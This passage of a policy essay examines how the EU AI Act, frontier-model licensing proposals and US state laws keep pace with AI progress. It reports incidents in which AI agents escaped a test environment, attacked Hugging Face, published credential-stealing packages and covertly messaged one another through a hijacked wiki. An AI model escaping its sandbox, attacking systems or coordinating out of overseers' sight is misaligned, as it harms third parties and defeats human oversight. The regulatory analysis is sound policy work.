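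The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so in December 2023 the threshold probably covered only GPT-4 and Google's new Gemini Ultra. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, but may argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users.

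The definition of AI also changed. The 2021 proposal listed techniques, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches. The final text dropped the list and defines AI by what it does, which is to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The first prediction supports this change, though critics had mostly complained that the list was so broad it covered ordinary statistics, not that it would become outdated.

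### Sixty-four months

The table compares the timetable with what the leading models could do. Its last column gives METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

| Stage | Date | Months since previous stage | Months since proposal | Time horizon of leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | April 2021 | – | 0 | about 9 seconds (GPT-3) |
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 32 | 32 | about 5 minutes (GPT-4) |
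| Entry into force | August 2024 | 8 | 40 | about 18 minutes (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| General-purpose duties apply | August 2025 | 12 | 52 | about 2 hours (GPT-5) |
| Commission can enforce them | August 2026 | 12 | 64 | probably over 16 hours |

The first four figures are METR's original estimates, and the last is a lower bound, because 16 hours is the most METR can measure reliably. In April 2021, GPT-3 could write a fluent paragraph and a few lines of code. By the time of the political agreement, GPT-4 was passing professional exams, and by the time the Act entered into force, models could fix small faults in existing software. In July 2025, just before the general-purpose duties began, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, AI agents were breaking into real companies' computers.

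Taken literally, the horizon grew more than 6,000-fold between the proposal and the start of the enforcement powers, doubling about every five months. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the early part of that growth is less impressive than it looks. The later part is harder to dismiss. The horizon rose more than 50-fold, from 18 minutes in August 2024, when the law was in force, to at least 16 hours in August 2026. That is nearly the 64-fold growth in the standard illustration of the pacing problem, and all of it came after the legislature had finished its work. Legislators chose the two-year delay to give companies time to comply and the Commission time to hire.

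The Act gives providers even more time for older models. A provider that put a model on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to make it comply, and many of those models will have been retired by then.

### The parts designed to change

A Verfassungsblog post published ten days after the political agreement recommended addressing the pacing problem by letting the Commission amend parts of the law itself and by creating a strong central AI Office. The final Act does both. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, or add other measures of capability, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. The Act leaves the details of the model duties to a code of practice and the details of the high-risk duties mainly to technical standards.

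The compute threshold needed attention soonest. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by the middle of 2025, and a model as capable as GPT-4, the best in the world in 2023, is now unremarkable. The EU reopened the Act in 2026 but did not change the threshold. It therefore now covers many models that its drafters would not have called frontier models, much as the doubling times would suggest. This does little harm as long as the Commission concentrates on the strongest models, which a low threshold is unlikely to miss.

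The code of practice did better. Nearly a thousand people helped write it, led by independent experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, and the code came out on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. Its safety chapter requires providers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control, which sounded speculative to many people in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other leading Western developers signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

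A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model, with staged access and vetted users, closely matched the code's suggested precautions. But Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful with a model that was good at hacking, so the match is weak evidence that the code changed anything. The code is voluntary. A company that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the European Union acknowledged in its 2026 amendment that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies. The same amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act.

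The technical standards for the AI Act were not ready in time. Private European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committees, which work by consensus and rely heavily on experts lent by companies, missed that date. Several countries were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules. By late 2025, makers of high-risk systems faced an August 2026 deadline without an agreed account of what they had to do.

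### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission responded by proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) approved the final text on 16 June, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply. The Omnibus took eight months, which is very fast for EU legislation, and it mainly delayed the Act.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay | Months from proposal to new date |
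|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months | 80 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months | 88 |

These rules were the main subject of the 2021 proposal. They will take effect after the duties for AI models, which negotiators added halfway through, and the wait from proposal to application will be longer than it was for the data protection regulation. The rules are still relevant, since employers still use software to sort applicants and banks still score borrowers. The delay arose from procedure after adoption, in committees and ministries that people who complain about slow legislatures rarely mention. The speed of AI doesn't explain it, because the missing standards concern things like record-keeping and data quality.

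The Omnibus also showed that the EU can legislate quickly when it agrees. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, flooded the social network X with sexualised images of real women and some children. Legislators responded by adding two bans to the bill, one on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and one on those that make child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, 11 months after the scandal. They also cover systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. An adequate safeguard must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The bans do not specify any technique, so a new kind of image generator should not make them obsolete, but providers will have to guess for a while at what is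 reasonable.

### What counts as a serious incident

The model duties had their first serious test in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, about 1,200 agents were involved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office about the incident.

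Whether it had to do so is unclear. Providers must report a "serious incident" to the AI Office without undue delay, but the Act defines the term only for AI systems, meaning products built for some use. Negotiators who added the duties for models in 2023 borrowed the definition without adapting it. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment". LawAI concludes that only harm to property could plausibly cover what happened at Hugging Face, and that "property" here appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, 700 agents can attack a company's servers without causing a serious incident, as long as they do no serious physical damage.

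The Commission has tried to fix this by interpretation. Its guidelines on the model rules count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, which means copying them out of a secure environment. But the phrase "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" could limit this to attacks on the model. LawAI argues that the word "self" shows that the model can be the attacker. The prefix is weak evidence that the guidelines cover a model's attacks on others, because a model that copies itself out breaches only its own developer's security. The code of practice is a better basis, because it tells signatories to report within five days when their model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach. However, neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

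OpenAI's record suggests that this uncertainty can leave incidents unreported. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the Act required a report, whereas LawAI thinks legal doubt may partly explain the omission. In June OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal, and the company has not said whether it reported the breach.

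In another case, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Nothing was stolen and nobody was hurt, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the episode fitted neither of the code's categories, security breaches and serious harm. OpenAI did eventually file a report. The Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported the incident before or after researchers exposed it. Agents secretly coordinating on somebody else's website is highly informative to a regulator worried about losing control of AI, but a list of harms drawn up for products will tend to miss it.

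### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company puts it on the market. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during testing, so whether the Commission can act on them may depend on this exemption.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it cannot. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes him as saying that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, was less certain but saw the same difficulty. The Act is product legislation centred on two events, placing a product on the market and putting it into service, and an agent's escape is neither of these.

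The Commission told Soares in September that providers must manage systemic risk from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. In October a Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

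The text partly supports each side. The exemption is plainly worded, and its exception for "testing in real world conditions" does not obviously help the Commission, because the Act uses that phrase to mean a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. But the Act also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, which would be odd if everything before sale were exempt. LawAI reports one reading that would reconcile these provisions, in which the duties bind a developer throughout its work on any model it plans to sell in the EU, but the Commission can enforce them only after release.

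This helps with some models more than others. Two models were involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, while the incident was under way, so the Act covered it by the end. But an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage, and LawAI's argument that the reporting duty covers this model depends on its connection with Sol. If the internal model had acted alone, the Act might not have applied. The 2023 negotiators were thinking about ChatGPT, and they did not solve the problem of models that developers keep for themselves.

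### The planned investigations

The model duties applied for a year before the Commission could investigate breaches or impose fines, powers it gained on 2 August 2026. Until then, even its access to the models depended on the companies' goodwill. Before the powers began, KFGO quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that OpenAI was offering access while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage.

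Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to a model, run its own evaluations, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model on the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It started with the mildest of these powers: Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient.

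On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the likely legal theory was that the break-ins might amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this theory the Commission would not have to argue that an escaped agent is a product on the market, but it would still have to persuade a court that the risk duties apply before sale. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

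Opening a formal investigation within five months of an incident would be quick by European standards, but the case against X under the Digital Services Act took another two years to produce a fine. The Commission also has few staff for this work. The Next Web reported that the unit with the new powers had 36 people, who can consult a panel of 60 outside scientists. Washington would probably retaliate against any fine, as it has treated earlier European action against American technology companies as an attack on US commerce.

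### Out of date, or repaired in time?

The 2021 proposal for the Act was out of date before adoption, as critics say, but the law that came into force in 2024 mostly was not. Within 13 months of ChatGPT's release, negotiators had agreed duties for general-purpose models. The broadest duty, to assess and reduce systemic risks, does not specify a kind of model or method of attack, so it has a fair chance of covering escaped agents, which nobody in the negotiations had in mind. An incident definition made for products and a scope that depends on sale fit worst, and negotiators carried both over from the original design.

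The AI Act's slow passage also helped legislators. The Digital Services Act went from proposal to adoption in 22 months. At that speed, the AI Act would have become law in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, probably with no more on general-purpose AI than the governments' sketchy clause. Amending it would have meant starting the legislative process again, against companies that had since grown much richer. The delay gave legislators the information that Collingridge said they lack early on, while the law was still easy to change. The timing was lucky, and a longer delay would have looked much worse.

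The repair gave the Commission powers that few other regulators have over frontier developers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, regards restricting a model's access to the market as one of the strongest. But he warns that a provider can say it has shut the model down and is now using a different one. The fifth prediction is that rules attached to products will have this weakness. The Commission has leverage mainly over companies that want European customers. It can keep a model out of Europe, but it cannot stop a developer in California from training the next one or using it internally.

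## The case for licensing frontier developers, 2023 to 2026

A government that licensed the training of frontier models could forbid developers to train one until it gave permission, as governments already do with opening a bank or selling a new medicine. The European Commission lacks this power. Without licences, developers can carry on while legislators argue, but under licensing they would have to wait for officials to decide, so slow officials would hold up the technology instead of falling behind it. If governments could enforce that wait, they would no longer have to plan for a permanent gap between law and technology.

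The internet offered governments few places to intervene. PGP spread because anyone could copy it, and BitTorrent could run without a company. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which can't be copied the way software can. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power is therefore an especially good place for governments to intervene. Officials can detect a large cluster of chips, deny people access to it, measure its capacity and trace it to a handful of suppliers. All four are harder with data and algorithms. The argument is much weaker once training has finished, because the trained model is a file that can be copied. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the parameters of the top open-weight models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

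### Seven points of control

The supply chain starts with the machines that make chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. Other machines might be able to produce high-end chips, but much less efficiently. The Dutch government already refuses to license exports of the extreme ultraviolet machines to China. It could also require ASML to sell only to factories that account for every advanced chip they make.

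Those factories are nearly as concentrated. In 2020 TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. A factory takes years to build, and a new manufacturing process has historically taken decades to mature. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, reports that a few factories still produce virtually all high-end AI chips. A licence could require a factory to ship them only to data centres that inspectors monitor. Barnett expects this to be considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

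Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres in the early 2020s, although Google and Amazon also design AI chips for their own use. Chip designs change every year or two, much faster than factories, so new chips could soon include a built-in means of enforcement. Sastry and colleagues describe a design in which a small processor on the chip would hold a digital certificate that a regulator would renew periodically. A chip with an expired certificate would slow down or stop. Designers could also restrict how fast a chip exchanges data with chips outside an approved group, which would make it hard to link thousands of chips for a training run but would not affect someone playing a video game.

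Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned most of the data centres outside China that could train large models in 2024, and rented much of that capacity to others. Some developers now build their own. A large data centre commonly takes more than a year to build, and its size and power supply make it hard to hide. A licence could require a data centre's owner to check who its customers are, report unusually large jobs and refuse any customer that has not passed a safety audit.

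Few companies can pay for a frontier training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models. This group changes faster than the chip makers. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years it had a leading model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that a development licence could require a company to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

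The same companies decide when to release models, and each may do so several times a year, so a regulator would have to work quickly. A release licence would resemble the approval of a new medicine, in that the developer would have to show that the model had passed specified tests. For an open-weight model, the period before release is the last chance to intervene. A company keeps control of a closed model after release because every request goes through its servers. It can check users' identities, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, and a licence could require it to do all three. An American order of June 2026, which took a model offline, relied on the same control over access.

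No government controls the whole AI supply chain. The Netherlands makes the key chipmaking machines, Taiwan has most of the factories, and the United States has most of the chip designers and AI developers. The United States has used its position to restrict China's supply of chips, but it cannot require a Chinese company to get a license before publishing a model.

### From Altman's testimony to rules for companies

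On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and take the licence away from companies that broke its safety standards. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also called for licences. In a survey that April, 70% of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance.

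Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues published a much more detailed proposal. They gave three reasons why ordinary rules about how people use a product would not be enough. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and users may discover them only after release. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread quickly. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and offered it to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites.

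A release licence would come too late if someone stole the model first, and would not cover a model that the developer kept for itself. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that governments might also license development. Americans already need a certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and laboratories must register before handling certain dangerous germs. But Anderljung's group thought licences might be excessive for the models of 2023. They wanted governments to invest first in safety standards, tests and expert staff, without which officials would have little basis for granting or refusing a licence.

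The federal government required companies to report information rather than obtain licenses. Two senators published a framework for a licensing agency in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. In October President Biden ordered companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to report large clusters of chips. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Meanwhile, work by Sastry and colleagues had shifted attention to how a government could enforce such rules, while others doubted that it could run a licensing system at all. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites several papers on the subject, including one by Neel Guha and colleagues on whether licensing is technically and institutionally feasible.

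By May 2025 Altman had changed his position and told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The debate had also moved on to which companies or models any rules should cover. In July 2025 Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued for regulating the large companies that develop frontier models, whatever models they build. They wrote that the duties could range from publishing safety information to operating licences and constant inspection, as in the nuclear industry. They did not argue for licences, and said they might disagree with each other about how far to go. A 2026 bill, the MONITOR Act, has since brought licensing back before Congress.

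### Compute, capability or company size

A licensing law must specify who needs a licence. A compute threshold is the easiest test to apply, because a developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. A 2024 California bill would have covered models above 10^26 FLOP, but the governor vetoed it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan explain how quickly this became less reliable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it had more time to work on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it was almost certainly below California's threshold. Developers have also put more computing into the later stages of training. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 used the same base model as its predecessor and that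 every improvement came from later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). By October, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at cybersecurity.

Even counting the operations is difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether to include computing used to produce artificial training data, or used in a run that failed and had to be restarted. If one model is used to find a better design for the next, the regulator would also have to decide whether the first model's training counts towards the second's total. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that officials could answer such questions but would have to keep revising the answers, and that developers would arrange their work to stay below the threshold.

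A capability test directly targets what people fear, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. But nobody can run the full test before the model exists, so a developer would have to train the model to find out whether training it required permission. The test also gives developers a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities, because finding one would trigger the duties. Much of the purpose of early regulation is to learn which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, so regulators would have little basis for applying a law that depended on those answers from the start.

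Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based on spending, which might, for example, cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI models. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators can keep track of them more easily. A duty on the company can also cover risks that do not come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging its security, a rival state stealing a valuable algorithm, or dozens of small models working together. If a company split itself up to stay under the limit, courts could use methods they already apply to banks and employers. The $1 billion figure would need revision as budgets grow, but a regulator would not have to decide each month what counts as a new model.

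The weakness is that once a dangerous capability becomes cheap to develop, a company far too small to need a licence can produce it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this problem. A sensible law would probably use company size to decide who needs a licence and capability tests to decide what the licence allows. It could keep a compute threshold only to find newcomers.

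### How fast a compute threshold erodes

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the number of years until it has fallen tenfold is

t = log 10 / log *r*

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (*r* = 3), *t* is about 2.1 years. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after that time, and a developer could reach it while staying well below a 10^26 threshold.

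The threefold figure rounds an older estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still cites that estimate, which covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Including the later stages gives a faster fall. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a level that someone else has already reached, which is the relevant measure for a threshold. It predicts a fall of about twentyfold over the next year, less than the 60× in its title.

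| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 | Compute needed after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | 5 × 10^24 |
| Usual round figure | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year | 10^23 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 9 months | about 10^22 |

If a law took 36 months from drafting to entry into force, its threshold would start out 27 times too high for the capability it was meant to catch if the compute needed fell at the usual rate, and 1,000 times too high at Epoch AI's rate. All these figures are uncertain, because developers rarely publish their training compute and tests become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the compute needed fell by between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold,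 and described its method as quite unreliable.

The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models, as the EU's has. At the same time, models below the threshold are gaining the capability that worried its drafters.

An agency could lower the threshold every year, but not indefinitely. A good gaming graphics card performs very roughly 10^14 operations a second, or 3 × 10^21 in a year. At Epoch AI's rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would come within reach of one such card in about four and a half years, and at the threefold rate in nine or ten, ignoring its memory limits. Barnett thinks that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible by then.

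The erosion might be slower for a developer with little computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes in method that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, it was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If the pattern holds, a developer confined to small runs gains less than the average suggests, and a limit on large runs would slow the progress that undermines the limit. But the largest of these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, one hundred-millionth of the threshold.

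### What gets past the controls

Licensing a few developers achieves little if others can soon offer the same abilities to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of the first publicly available closed model to reach a given score and the day a major open-weight model that scored as well had its parameters made public. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, the gap was 64 days. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

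Public test scores probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The lag also varies with the subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

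CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature in dismissing the argument over restricting Anthropic's Mythos. But a user of GLM-5.2 faces fewer obstacles. The model refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

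One way to close the gap is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and needed about 3% of its training compute. In the autumn of 2026, American security agencies and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Moonshot had said that its K3 model owed its progress to an original design. In a Chinese opinion column, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, She Zongming (2026) argues that K3.1 Pro supports this claim, because Moonshot improved it after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This is weak evidence, since Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier. A licence could require developers to identify large customers and investigate suspicious requests, but anyone can distil an open-weight model in private.

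Smuggling weakens the controls on hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Barnett estimates that a frontier training run needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so even the lowest smuggling estimate could be enough for one run if a single developer gathered and connected the chips. Smuggled chips also leave no sales records for inspectors to follow. Developers may eventually learn to train a large model across many clusters, each too small to need a licence. Barnett suggests that limiting the memory of unlicensed clusters might prevent this. If not, governments could require licences for smaller clusters, but tracking those would be harder and more intrusive.

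A training licence also doesn't cover what people do with a finished model. A model like o1 gives better answers when it has more time to work, so a user with enough chips can get better results from it than its developer saw in testing. This matters less if dangerous results require the computing power of a large data centre, since regulators could already be watching those. But running a model normally takes far less hardware than training it, often just a few chips.

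A release licence would also not cover models that developers use only internally, such as the one that did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. Raschka compares the scores of released models, but points out that companies may have reached those scores earlier with private ones. The best model sold to the public may therefore be three months ahead of the best open-weight model but well behind the models that developers' own staff use. Only a licence for development, or one covering everything the company does, would cover those internal models.

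### What a lead of months is worth

Researchers who find a security flaw commonly keep it secret until the manufacturer has had time to fix it, and Anderljung and colleagues proposed treating dangerous model capabilities similarly. If a licensed developer finds that its new model can break into hospital systems, the hospitals could use that model to find and fix the weaknesses before everyone can get a copy. A few months can be enough to repair a lot of software. Sastry and colleagues also expect the most capable models to keep needing the most computing power, so the leading developers would remain few and visible even as older capabilities spread.

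Defenders would have to work quickly, however, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

The lead also limits how long a regulator can take. Suppose officials need six months to approve a model and the best open-weight developer is three months behind. If that developer works independently, it will publish an equally capable model before the officials finish, and the public will get the version with fewer safeguards first. If it depends on distilling released models, delaying the release will also delay its copy. The dispute over Moonshot's methods therefore matters for how long a licensing review could reasonably last.

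### Protecting incumbents and concentrating power

Licences can protect the companies that already have them. Critics suspected that Altman, the head of the leading company, wanted this protection as soon as he asked for licensing, and several contributors to Anderljung and colleagues' proposal worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, and suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Banking gives the worry some support. Americans opened more than 100 new banks in a typical year before the financial crisis of 2008, and hardly any for several years after regulators tightened the rules. But Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that low interest rates and weak demand would have caused at least three-quarters of the fall even without the tighter rules.

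A size test like the $1 billion one answers part of this objection. It would exempt start-ups, and for a company spending that much on AI, compliance would cost little compared with chips. The market is also highly concentrated even without licences. But the test does not help large developers of open-weight models, who cannot promise to withdraw a model or monitor its users. A licence with those conditions would amount to a ban and would remove some of the strongest competition the closed companies have. Ball, who co-wrote the size test, has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells closed models. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, quotes him describing a world dominated by open-weight models as "a dystopian hellscape".

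Licensing would also give great power to whoever grants the licences. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and advocate of open models, argued in 2023 that strict controls on development would leave the most powerful technology in the hands of governments and a few companies. Sastry and colleagues also warn that officials could use control over computing to suppress dissent, that companies could capture the regulator, and that an attacker who found a way to switch off chips remotely could cause enormous damage. They recommend leaving personal and small-scale computing alone, using controls only where punishment after the event would come too late, and regularly reviewing which chips need controlling.

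They also discuss dividing the power to approve the largest training runs among several bodies. Chips would start such a run only after each body had digitally signed it, much as some nuclear weapons can be armed only with authorisation from more than one person. That would make it harder for one official to abuse the power, but any one of the bodies could also block useful research.

A licensing law could instead limit the regulator through published criteria, a right of appeal and a fixed deadline for decisions. The deadline would matter most for the pacing problem. If a missed deadline meant refusal, officials could stop a company by doing nothing. If it meant approval, an understaffed agency would again fall behind the technology, and the public would bear the risk.

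## State laws on frontier developers, 2024 to 2026

No American state requires a licence to develop a frontier model. California's legislature came closest in 2024, when it passed a bill that would have forbidden companies to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws, which mainly make large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators chose disclosure partly because nobody knew which detailed rules would work, and partly because the industry would tolerate it.

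### From a veto to a disclosure law

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047 in February 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that even Europeans who favoured strict rules would have found the bill too burdensome.

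Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual step for a state bill (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it looked only at the largest and most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. The final text let a state agency revise the compute figure from 2027, but not the $100 million one, so other critics were only half right to complain that nobody could update the threshold as training methods improved.

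Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out their approach, "trust but verify", in which companies choose their own safety measures but must disclose enough for others to check them. In July 2025 Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow this approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The governor had complained that SB 1047 ignored small models, but the law he signed requires even less of small developers. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. A developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and post a report on each new frontier model before offering it to anyone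 else. It must send the state's emergency office its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses only internally. It must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

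The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes a legal duty once it is published, although the company still decides what to promise.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. The original text also covered distilled models, probably because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap and capable model, that January. CSIS points out that the text would not have covered an equally dangerous small model made by another technique. Amendments in March 2026 removed distillation and adopted California's definitions. This is small but clear evidence for the first prediction, that rules naming a technology quickly become outdated, since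 New York dropped the term before the law took effect.

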